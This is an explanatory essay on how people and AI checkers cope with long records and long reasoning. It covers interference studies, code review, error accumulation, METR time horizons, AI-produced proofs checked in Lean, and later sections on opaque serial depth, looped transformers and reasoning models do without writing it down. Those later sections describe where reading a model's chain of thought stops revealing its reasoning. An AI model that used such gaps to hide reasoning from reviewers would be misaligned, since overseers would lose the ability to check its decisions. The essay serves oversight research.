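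The strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 57% of the time even at 10-back, where guessing among the 20 possible letters would succeed about 5% of the time. Its same-or-different answers were right 72% of the time, only a little above the 67% it would have scored by always answering "different". With worked examples that went from 1-back up to 10-back, it named the right letter 72% of the time, and its same-or-different answers were right 85% of the time. A person could not do nearly as well from memory, but the model had every letter in its context, and a person with the letters written down would find the 10-back task easy. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether models have anything like a four-chunk store.

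### When old values pile up

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests models for what psychologists call proactive interference, in which older information gets in the way of recalling its replacement. The n-back task barely tests this weakness. The models read a stream that repeatedly gave new values for 46 categories, such as "tools" and "landform", in mixed order, then had to give the latest value in each category. The number of values per category ranged from 3 to 400, so the longest streams had 18,400 entries.

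Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of values, so a model lost about as many percentage points between 10 and 20 values as between 200 and 400. The medium-sized and large models began with perfect scores. At 400 values the large ones were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero. At first the wrong answers were mostly recent values from the right category, like the errors people made in Oberauer's experiment. When interference was heavy, the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

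Longer streams also contain more text, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but got fewer than 5% right with all 46, so text length alone can't explain the failure. Across 30 open models, model size predicted resistance to interference, but context window length did not.

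Telling the models to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten points at 100 values per category, and the errors then clustered around the place where the instruction appeared. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a made-up exchange in which the user had already asked for the values and received an answer, so that everything before it looked like a finished task. With this exchange inserted, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. An agent that works for hours could benefit from a fresh start with only the current facts, although someone or something would have to decide which facts are current.

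Wang and Sun contrast the models with people, whose recall in earlier psychological experiments stopped getting worse after a certain number of replacements. A person still couldn't do the large version unaided, because nobody can hold 46 values in mind. With the log open, a person would do very well, though slowly, by searching for the last entry in each category. A model that can run a search program can use the same method and avoid the problem.

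The tests ended in May 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the point at which accuracy collapses has probably moved. Models can now clearly keep more text available word for word than people can, but they have not always used it reliably, as GPT-5's trouble with the box-opening game showed. Their performance also depends heavily on how the surrounding software manages the context, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

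For a checker, trouble is most likely in a long record full of near-duplicates. An agent's log may contain six versions of the same function and a dozen results of the same test, only the last of which is valid. If the agent's final report cites a test result, it is worth checking whether that result came from the final version of the code.

### Defects spread over several places

The refund fault is what software researchers call a delocalised defect, one that people can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) examined whether reviewers with more working memory find more of these defects. Fifty developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small change and two large ones, of seven files each, to a text editor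 whose code they probably did not know. The researchers added defects to the few already present, for a total of 22 across the three changes, six of them delocalised.

In one delocalised defect, a function for moving a column expected the old position before the new one, but another part of the code supplied them in the reverse order. Each part looked reasonable alone. A local defect, such as a boundary check that was off by one, was visible in a single place.

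Forty-five participants also took a working-memory test in which they solved small sums and, after each one, saw a letter to remember for later. Those with higher scores tended to find more of the delocalised defects. This association was moderate, and it almost disappeared for other defects. The contrast suggests that the scores didn't only reflect effort or general skill, which should have helped participants find more defects of every type. However, the comparison rests on six defects, and the researchers did not change anyone's working memory, so another trait that helps people combine information could be responsible. Baum and colleagues conclude that reviewers with average memories can do valuable work.

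Reviewers in the experiment also caught a larger share of the defects in the small change, but they always reviewed it first, so they may have been less tired. The researchers also varied the order of the parts within the large changes, placing related parts together or far apart. Keeping related parts together seemed to help, but the result was inconclusive.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined whether a file's place in the review list, which is usually alphabetical, was related to hidden bugs in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request that changed it did so in a commit described with a word such as "fix" or "error". The rate rose from 56.7% for files in first place to 61.5% for those in thirtieth place. The trend is statistically clear in a sample this large, but it is tiny. The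 correlation is 0.022, so position accounts for about 0.05% of the variation.

Even this small trend may not come from reviewers' attention. Files late in the alphabet may differ in complexity or in how often people change them, and the analysis did not control for either. The bug label, which applied to 57.5% of the files, is also imprecise and probably covers a lot of routine maintenance and some bugs older than the review. In an earlier survey by the same team, more than half of the developers said they don't follow the alphabetical order. Better evidence that order affects reviewers comes from an experiment with 106 people, cited by Rahman and colleagues, in which participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. Fatigue or fading attention could explain that result as well as a full working memory could.

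The bug rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that small changes give reviewers too little context and large ones overload them, but they measured neither. The lower rate at ten files could have other causes, such as the kind of change that tends to involve ten files, so it would be a mistake to tell agents to submit their work in batches of ten.

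Reviewers commented less on each file as pull requests grew. Each additional file lowered the odds of a given file receiving any comment by about 8.7%, which compounds to a drop of about 60% over ten additional files. A missing comment can also mean that the file was fine. Files later counted as buggy had somewhat higher odds of receiving a comment, which suggests that reviewers partly sensed where the risk was but did not remove it.

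Neither study tested how well people review an agent's work. It is reasonable to apply the findings on delocalised defects to agent-written code, because the reviewer has to make the same connection between parts of the code whoever wrote it. The case for applying the findings on order and size is weaker, because those effects were small or hard to interpret even for the projects studied.

### A defect with five conditions

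Suppose the agent also adds protection against paying the same refund twice. The shop's system sometimes sends a payment request again after a network failure, so the agent gives every refund a reference, and the system ignores any request whose reference it has seen before. Five files each add one part to the reference:

| File | Part added to the reference | What a reviewer may think |
|---|---|---|
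| 2 | Customer number | Two customers can't have the same reference |
| 5 | Amount | Refunds of different sizes stay separate |
| 7 | Date | Tomorrow's refund won't clash with today's |
| 9 | Payment method | Card and gift-card refunds stay separate |
| 13 | Returns centre | Parcels sent to different places stay separate |

Each part makes the reference more specific, so each file looks like an improvement. But suppose a customer returns two €40 shirts in separate parcels. Both parcels reach the same returns centre on the same day, and both refunds go to the customer's card. The refunds get the same reference, so the system ignores the second as a repeat of the first, and the customer is €40 short.

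Any two genuine refunds can match or differ in each of the five parts, which makes 32 combinations. The system pays both refunds correctly in every combination except the one where all five parts match. A reviewer who considers the parts two or three at a time will find no fault, because the refunds could still differ in one of the other parts.

Carefully designed tests can also miss the fault. A tester could try every combination of any four parts with sixteen tests, by running every case in which an even number of parts match. All sixteen would pass, because the faulty case has five matches, an odd number.

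An experienced reviewer may find the fault quickly by asking whether two different refunds can ever have the same reference. This question turns the five parts into one chunk, the reference, and leaves only two things to compare. It also suggests building the reference from a unique number for each return, which would fix the fault. The four-variable limit therefore applies to reviewers who don't see such a shortcut. To see it here, the reviewer must first realise that the five lines in five files all build the same reference.

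### What notes and diagrams restore

Notes work well against plain forgetting. Cowan mentions people who recalled more digits in a memory test by learning to store some of them on their fingers. People in the box-opening game also did better with a record of their moves. If the programmer writes "refund amount now in cents" when she reads the second file, she no longer has to remember it through the next nine. She can also list every place that uses the amount and tick them off one at a time, so she never has to hold more than one or two facts in mind at once.

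A list helps with the refund reference in the same way, once the reviewer knows what to put on it. With all five parts on one page, she can read them as a single reference and ask when two references would be identical. But notes contain only what their writer thought worth recording. If she sees the date in the seventh file as a harmless detail, she won't write it down, and the list won't show her that it belongs with the other four parts.

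People also can't always combine information that is in front of them. Halford's participants could see the charts and did not need to memorise the data, but they still performed at chance when five variables interacted. Notes free working memory for reasoning, but they do not raise the number of variables a person can relate at once. A problem that exceeds this limit has to be described with fewer variables or split into steps that someone can check separately.

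A diagram sometimes provides such a description, if its form suits the question. According to *Flexibility in data interpretation* (2013), tables are at least as good as graphs for reading off single values, while graphs are often better for seeing how values relate. A table suits a reviewer who wants to know the unit of one amount, but a drawing with arrows between files is probably better for showing where that amount goes next.

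People can also misread diagrams. Ali recorded people thinking aloud while interpreting bar graphs or line graphs of three variables. A significant proportion of those given line graphs misinterpreted them or could not interpret them at all, apparently because the lines stood out so much that they hid the other relationships. Nobody made these errors with bar graphs. Three variables are within the limit that Halford's team found, so the type of graph caused the difficulty. A reviewer who relies on an agent's diagram of its own change should therefore trace at least one value through the code and compare its route with the arrows.

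## Long chains of written reasoning

Notes and diagrams make facts easy to look up, but a checker still has to work through an argument one step at a time. In a long argument, the writer has many chances to make a mistake, and the checker has just as many chances to miss one or to object to something correct.

### One decision at a time

When people have to make two quick decisions in close succession, the second is usually delayed. In the classic experiment, participants hear a tone and say whether it is high or low, then see a letter and press a key to identify it. Experimenters vary the gap between the tone and the letter from about 50 milliseconds to a second. People respond to the letter about as fast as if it were their only task when the gap is long, but they can be several hundred milliseconds slower when it is short, even though one response uses the voice and the other a hand. In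 1931 the psychologist Charles Telford named this delay the psychological refractory period, after the short pause a nerve cell needs before it can fire again.

The usual explanation is that people can perceive two things at once but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, 300 to choose a response and 100 to make it, or 500 in all. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, the participant has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but is still choosing a response to the tone until 400. This 250-millisecond delay raises the response time for the letter from 500 milliseconds to 750. A gap of 300 milliseconds or more between the tone and the letter causes no delay, and each millisecond below 300 adds a millisecond of delay. Real results roughly follow this pattern.

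Practice can greatly shorten the delay, and psychologists disagree about whether the bottleneck is a fixed feature of the brain or partly a strategy. These experiments also involve decisions that take a fraction of a second, whereas one step of a proof can take minutes. But there are other reasons for deliberate reasoning to be serial. Each step usually depends on the result of the one before, and working memory has little room to hold two arguments at once. A chess player, for example, works out one line of moves and then goes back to try another.

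A language model's written reasoning is serial too, since each forward pass adds one token, but a company can run many copies of the model at once. Several people can also divide a long argument among themselves if it splits into parts and someone checks how the parts fit together.

### How small errors add up

Suppose someone carries out each step of a task correctly with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the probability of getting all n steps right is p^n. Solving p^n = 0.5 for n gives the number of steps they can complete without a mistake half the time, n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). Replacing 0.5 with 0.99 gives the number they can complete without a mistake 99% of the time.

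| Accuracy per step | Steps completed correctly half the time | Steps completed correctly 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

A model with a tenth of the error rate can manage tasks about ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that progress can look slow on tests with short questions while the length of tasks models can complete grows fast. The figures in the last column are about 69 times smaller, and they matter more to anyone who wants to rely on the work without checking it.

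Length also makes the checker more likely to object to a sound argument. If she wrongly objects to a sound step with probability f, the probability of at least one false alarm in a sound argument of n steps is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For 1,000 steps and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, this is 63%.

An alarm from such a checker is weak evidence of a flaw. Suppose that half of the 1,000-step arguments she receives are sound and half contain one false step, which she catches 90% of the time. She will raise an alarm about 63% of the sound arguments and 96% of the flawed ones, so an alarm raises the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 60%. If she raises no alarm, the probability falls to 9%. She can clear up many false alarms by rechecking the steps she flagged. This works badly if she senses that something is wrong but can't say where, or if she has misunderstood a definition, because she will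 probably object to the same step again.

Both formulas assume that every step has the same chance of error, regardless of what happened at the other steps, but real errors often cluster. Suppose a writer makes no mistakes in half of all arguments, because the topic is familiar, and gets 99.8% of steps right in the rest. The average accuracy per step is still 99.9%, but an argument of 693 steps now has a 62% chance of being flawless instead of 50%. The formula for success also underestimates the chance of success when writers notice and repair their own mistakes, as mathematicians and coding agents often do. It overestimates that chance if the later steps are harder or the writer gets tired.

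### Adding up a thousand numbers

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep carrying out a simple plan. They gave each model a list of five-letter words paired with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the seven small and medium-sized models, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15.

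The models also became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Much larger models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Hu and Lewis saw something similar in the n-back task, where models kept copying their own wrong answers.

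This effect makes errors cluster after the first one, so a checker who finds one mistake in the record has good reason to look harder at everything after it. The effect does not make a flawless run less likely, because a flawless run contains no errors to copy.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in the text. Another possible reason is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each new turn from scratch.

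Written reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. The researchers measured how many additions a model could complete in a single answer at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 fell short of that rate at just two additions, while DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in writing, managed about 200. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it averaged less than one error per 4,500 or so additions.

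Agents can write a short program that adds the numbers without mistakes, so the experiment is more informative about work that is hard to hand over to a program, such as reading a series of documents and keeping track of what they establish. But real tasks of that kind have more varied steps, and some of their mistakes are easy to undo. The models tested date from 2025, so today's can probably handle longer chains.

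### Tasks that take a person a week

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of realistic tasks by how long they take human experts. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The models work as agents that can write out their reasoning and use tools, and most of the tasks involve software.

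In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's updated measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which METR estimated how long a person would take. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months.

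Doubling the time a task takes people adds more difficulty for AI models at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time for the length of tasks that models can complete may hide large differences in how much the models improved from one doubling to the next.

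An agent can also be unreliable on tasks within its 50% horizon. If an agent failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, one that completed 40-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Agents that test and repair their own work may do better. Even so, someone checking a week's worth of work has to find out whether it is one of the failures, and redoing the task to compare results would take her a week.

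### From an AI's proof to an accepted theorem

Mathematics is the clearest case for studying long reasoning, because a proof is a chain of steps and one invalid step can leave the theorem unproved. Models have also advanced most visibly in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. By late November there was also a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) credits that proof to the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic.

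3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The textbook method for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network, takes about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had failed to lower either exponent, and computer scientists had assumed that nobody could, using that assumption as evidence that many other problems are hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. With a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM would save about 1% of the steps even if the method had no overhead. Nobody could confirm such a result by timing a program, so checking it means checking the proof.

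An internal Anthropic model developed the algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The session ran to 16 million output tokens with no human input. Reading all of them at 238 words a minute would take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour days, but a reader can judge a proof without reading the search that led to it.

Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, and their paper appeared in early October. They had already tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success, and that experience must have helped them check the algorithm so quickly.

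They also made the proof easier to check. The model had derived some results that it could have cited and used more algebra than it needed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams replaced the model's route from the central algorithm to 3SUM with published reductions, which are methods for turning one problem into another. That left mostly a single new algorithm to check. It takes two long, thin tables of numbers and computes selected entries of their product without computing all the others. A reader who trusts the published reductions can focus on that algorithm and treat the rest as a few familiar chunks.

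Once the paper was complete, an internal Anthropic model translated its main results into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean version covers the new running times for 3SUM and shortest paths with whole-number inputs, along with every earlier result they depend on. The paper's results for real-number inputs are not listed as translated.

Another result settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. The obvious method of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent is the lowest power of n that any method can approach, and by 2024 mathematicians knew only that it lay between 2 and about 2.371. OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4. The proof shows both that a method with this exponent exists and that no method can do better.

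OpenAI released the existence half in October, and people have since checked it by proving it again. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that Rafael Pass found an independent proof and that three other researchers extended the result to every field, meaning every number system with the usual arithmetic. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) was also available by 27 October. A new proof by another route is better evidence than a second reading of the old one, because it is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

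OpenAI released the other half on 24 November in a 111-page manuscript. It shows that if a faster method existed, it could repeatedly shrink certain networks until they were smaller than the minimum size proved in companion papers. The main check on this half so far is a Lean proof. Maier explains that the Lean theorem concerns programs that add, subtract and multiply, and gives their exponent as 9/4. The manuscript also allows division and states a minimum number of operations for every table size, and the Lean proof covers neither. A 1973 result closes most of the gap over division by showing that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

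Experts' expectations would have been a poor guide to either result, and a checker who objected that either was too surprising to be true would have raised a false alarm. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier that says the 3SUM assumption is widely believed, partly because of the many failed attempts to refute it.

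### What a proof checker guarantees

In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from the axioms or from something already proved. People or models can produce the proof by any method, automated or not. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. It checks the last step as strictly as the first, so the length of the argument hardly matters. Several independent kernels exist, so anyone who doubts one can check the proof with another.

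Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much labour to write, but models now do most of this work. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week to write out this way. At that rate, the 111-page manuscript would have taken more than two years, and research mathematics is denser than a textbook.

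noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes OpenAI's August 2026 release, in which all ten results came with a Lean proof. Only some of the 372 results released in October had one, according to Aaronson. OpenAI later withdrew three of the October manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof. Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, rejects this kind of error, which a tired reader can easily miss.

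A kernel can't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. If a formal version of 3SUM let the computer handle numbers of any length in a single step, a program could pack the whole list into one number, with a digit for every possible value, and multiply it by itself. The digits of the answer would show which sums of two numbers occur, so the program could solve 3SUM in roughly n steps. Lean would accept a correct proof of this, but the theorem wouldn't apply to real computers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoid the problem by limiting how long a number the computer can handle in one step. A human reader has to check that the formal definition includes that limit.

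Checking the statement takes much less reading than checking the proof. The statement for the matrix exponent is short and readable, while its proof fills a long manuscript and relies on several other manuscripts. But the reader must still know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition, and should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own. OpenAI set up its Lean theorem for a tool called Comparator, which checks that a proof establishes exactly the given statement using only Lean's three standard axioms.

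People can also accept a proof long before they understand it. When Aaronson wrote about the October release the day after it came out, almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. The website Hexagon labels its papers by how well humans understand them. Anthropic (2026), *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, has a Lean proof and is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

The gap between checking an argument and understanding it is older than AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten proof, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition instead of the details, and Fortnow had none. For some later theorems, he gave up on fully understanding the proof and trusted the authors and other readers.

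A reliable step-by-step check is enough to decide whether a theorem is true, but understanding the proof matters for what people do with it next. The matrix manuscript also contains a lower bound on how large a circuit must be to tell whether all the items in a list are different. It is the first bound for a problem of this kind to grow faster than the length of the list, and mathematicians had sought one since the 1970s. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that nobody at OpenAI noticed the bound until two outside mathematicians, who had read the published proof, pointed it out.

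### Work without a proof checker

The programmer at the online shop could, in principle, ask for a proof that the agent's code is correct, but she would first have to define "correct". If she chose "the system never pays two refunds with the same reference", the faulty code from the previous section would pass, because it ignores the second shirt's refund for having the same reference as the first. The customer would still be €40 short. A better definition would be "the system pays every genuine refund exactly once", but then someone has to define a genuine refund in terms of parcels, customers and repeated network messages. Writing that definition requires much of the insight needed to find the fault.

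Many tasks can't be stated exactly, such as judging whether a report is fair, whether a design will suit its users or which research question is worth a year's work. Sometimes the measure of success is clear but the result comes too late to help, as when a company has to wait months to learn whether a plan has worked. Even in software, where much of the checking is automatic, tests and compilers check only what someone has thought to specify.

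Models also seem to be weaker at such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this to training, since reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can mark the answers, as in coding and mathematics. In METR's update, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can be trusted with a week of work that calls for judgement, where no kernel can catch its mistakes.

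## Reasoning that models do without writing it down

When no proof checker can verify an agent's work, a reviewer can read the agent's chain of thought to find out why it made a decision. That helps only if the agent wrote down the reasoning that mattered. Models also do some reasoning inside the network before producing each token, and the strongest models of late 2026 can do much more of it than their predecessors.

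### How much fits into one forward pass

Almost all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In a forward pass, each layer takes lists of numbers, called activations, from the layer below and calculates new ones for the layer above. The activations at the top determine the next token. One layer can do a huge number of calculations in parallel, but a long series of calculations, where each depends on the result of the previous one, requires many layers.

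A model can draw on the activations of earlier tokens, but that does not lift the limit, because only higher layers can use a result from the 60th layer. Only the token the model has just produced goes back into the first layer. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there in the next pass.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations between one readable step and the next. To find it, they break the network into operations on one or two numbers, such as addition, and count how many must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then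 two pairs of sums, then the last two sums.

A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a simple function to the product (1), for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3. Doubling both layers to eight units would raise the total only to 11, while adding a third layer of four units to the original network would raise it to 13.

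The formal definition covers every circuit that computes the same function f as the network:

Depth(f) = min over C of (max over P of length(P))

Here C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes f, and P is any path through it from input to output. Without the limit on size, a huge table of answers to every possible input could make a long calculation look shallow. Nobody can search all the circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds.

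For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662 steps, and doubling the text would add only 20. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out a chain of more than 11 million steps, with a readable token at least every 11,662 steps.

Larger models are not always deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), less than half the figure for Gemma 3 12B. The larger design uses only some of its parameters for each token and has just 28 layers.

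The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole block of text and then revises it up to 48 times. If people can follow the intermediate drafts, the model is about 1.1 times as deep as a comparable ordinary model. If they can't, its depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of revisions, which in practice is 12 to 16.

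Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule for deciding which tokens count as readable. Tokens qualify if the model first learned them from material people can understand, and if nobody has since altered the model to use them for another kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model. But it would still count a chain of thought as readable if later training had turned it into gibberish, so Sheffield and colleagues also want developers to test readability directly.

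### What looping the layers changes

A looped transformer sends the activations through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where Sheffield and colleagues developed their measure, gives a rule of thumb for the depth of a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ T + 17)

The width is the number of activations per token in each layer, and both logarithms are rounded up. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and about a million tokens of text, the depth is 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Looping through all 60 layers twice doubles the depth to 10,680, the same as an ordinary network with 120 layers. The looped network does about as much calculation as the 120-layer one but stores only half as many layers. It still produces a token after each pass and can still write out a chain of thought.

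In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write out long reasoning, as GPT-4 did.

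Looping makes it easy to increase a model's depth quickly. Redwood Research found that the depth of open-weight models had grown slowly and that none exceeded 17,000, so doubling it by looping would match years of ordinary growth. Several experts told Kahn that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

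A much larger change would be to feed the network's top-layer activations back in at the bottom in place of a token, which researchers call latent reasoning. In the 60-layer example, a thousand such steps would form an unbroken chain of 5.34 million calculations without producing any text along the way.

### How long a task a model can do in its head

*Think Fast*, a paper from June 2026, measures unwritten reasoning with a no-chain-of-thought time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning. The measure resembles METR's time horizon for AI agents, except that those agents can reason in writing and use tools. The paper drew on 43 benchmarks, or sets of test questions, on subjects from arithmetic and chess to computer security.

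The method fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The odds of success are (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon, t is the time the task takes people and b is the steepness of the curve. The fit corrects for lucky guesses and allows for errors in the human times. People could use pencil, paper and a calculator, so the horizon compares what a model does without writing with what people do with those aids. Few people could do a task that takes three minutes with those aids entirely in their heads.

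GPT-5.5, released earlier in 2026, had a horizon of about 3 minutes, and the paper estimated that horizons doubled every 373 days. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, so the 3-minute figure is only a rough estimate of its ability.

GPT-6 Astra came out about three months after the paper. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks researchers ran it on, which left too few hard tasks to show where its success rate would drop. The fitted horizon was 2.5 hours, and the interval had no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour, and their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

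The estimate depends on how many benchmarks the researchers invent. It is over an hour with one and between 13 and 28 minutes with twenty. One critic objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on tasks of two to four hours, and that it might well get half of them right. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and the data support only a figure above 8 minutes. The objection is sound, because the upper end of the estimate comes from an assumption about tasks nobody has run.

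The horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter, at about 1.5 minutes with the invented tasks and about one minute without them, so it hardly depends on the disputed assumption. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and with the invented tasks h is 18.7 minutes and b is 0.554, so t = 18.7/4^(1/0.554), or about 1.5 minutes. The 80% horizon is the better guide for someone who wants to rely on Astra's quick answers. The 50% horizon is more useful to a checker worried about unseen reasoning, because reasoning that succeeds only half the time can still shape what an agent does.

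Astra's accuracy without written reasoning also varied greatly from one kind of task to another:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2 pattern puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra's horizon was under a minute on KenKen and crosswords. These puzzles often require a player to try an entry, follow its consequences and undo it, which probably takes more successive steps than a forward pass allows.

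Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and gained 19.5 percentage points on average, so the improvement is real even though its size in minutes is uncertain. At the earlier pace of doubling, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years.

### Questions with several steps

Another test used questions that require a model to recall several facts in turn. One starts from Belgrade's airport, which bears the name of an inventor. The model has to recall the inventor, count the letters in the surname and find the chemical element with that atomic number, but may write only the element's name. Harder versions describe Belgrade indirectly, so that each adds another fact to recall:

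| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Einstein's birthplace" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor. The researcher behind the test ran each version 20 or 50 times and checked that the models had used no reasoning tokens. Most of the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers in training, but it may have guessed some without working through every step.

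A person who knew the facts could answer the hardest version in under two minutes, yet Astra usually failed. So its horizon of perhaps 15 to 40 minutes doesn't mean that it can do everything a person can do in that time. A competition problem may take a student half an hour because the right idea is hard to find, and a model that finds the idea immediately may need only a few steps.

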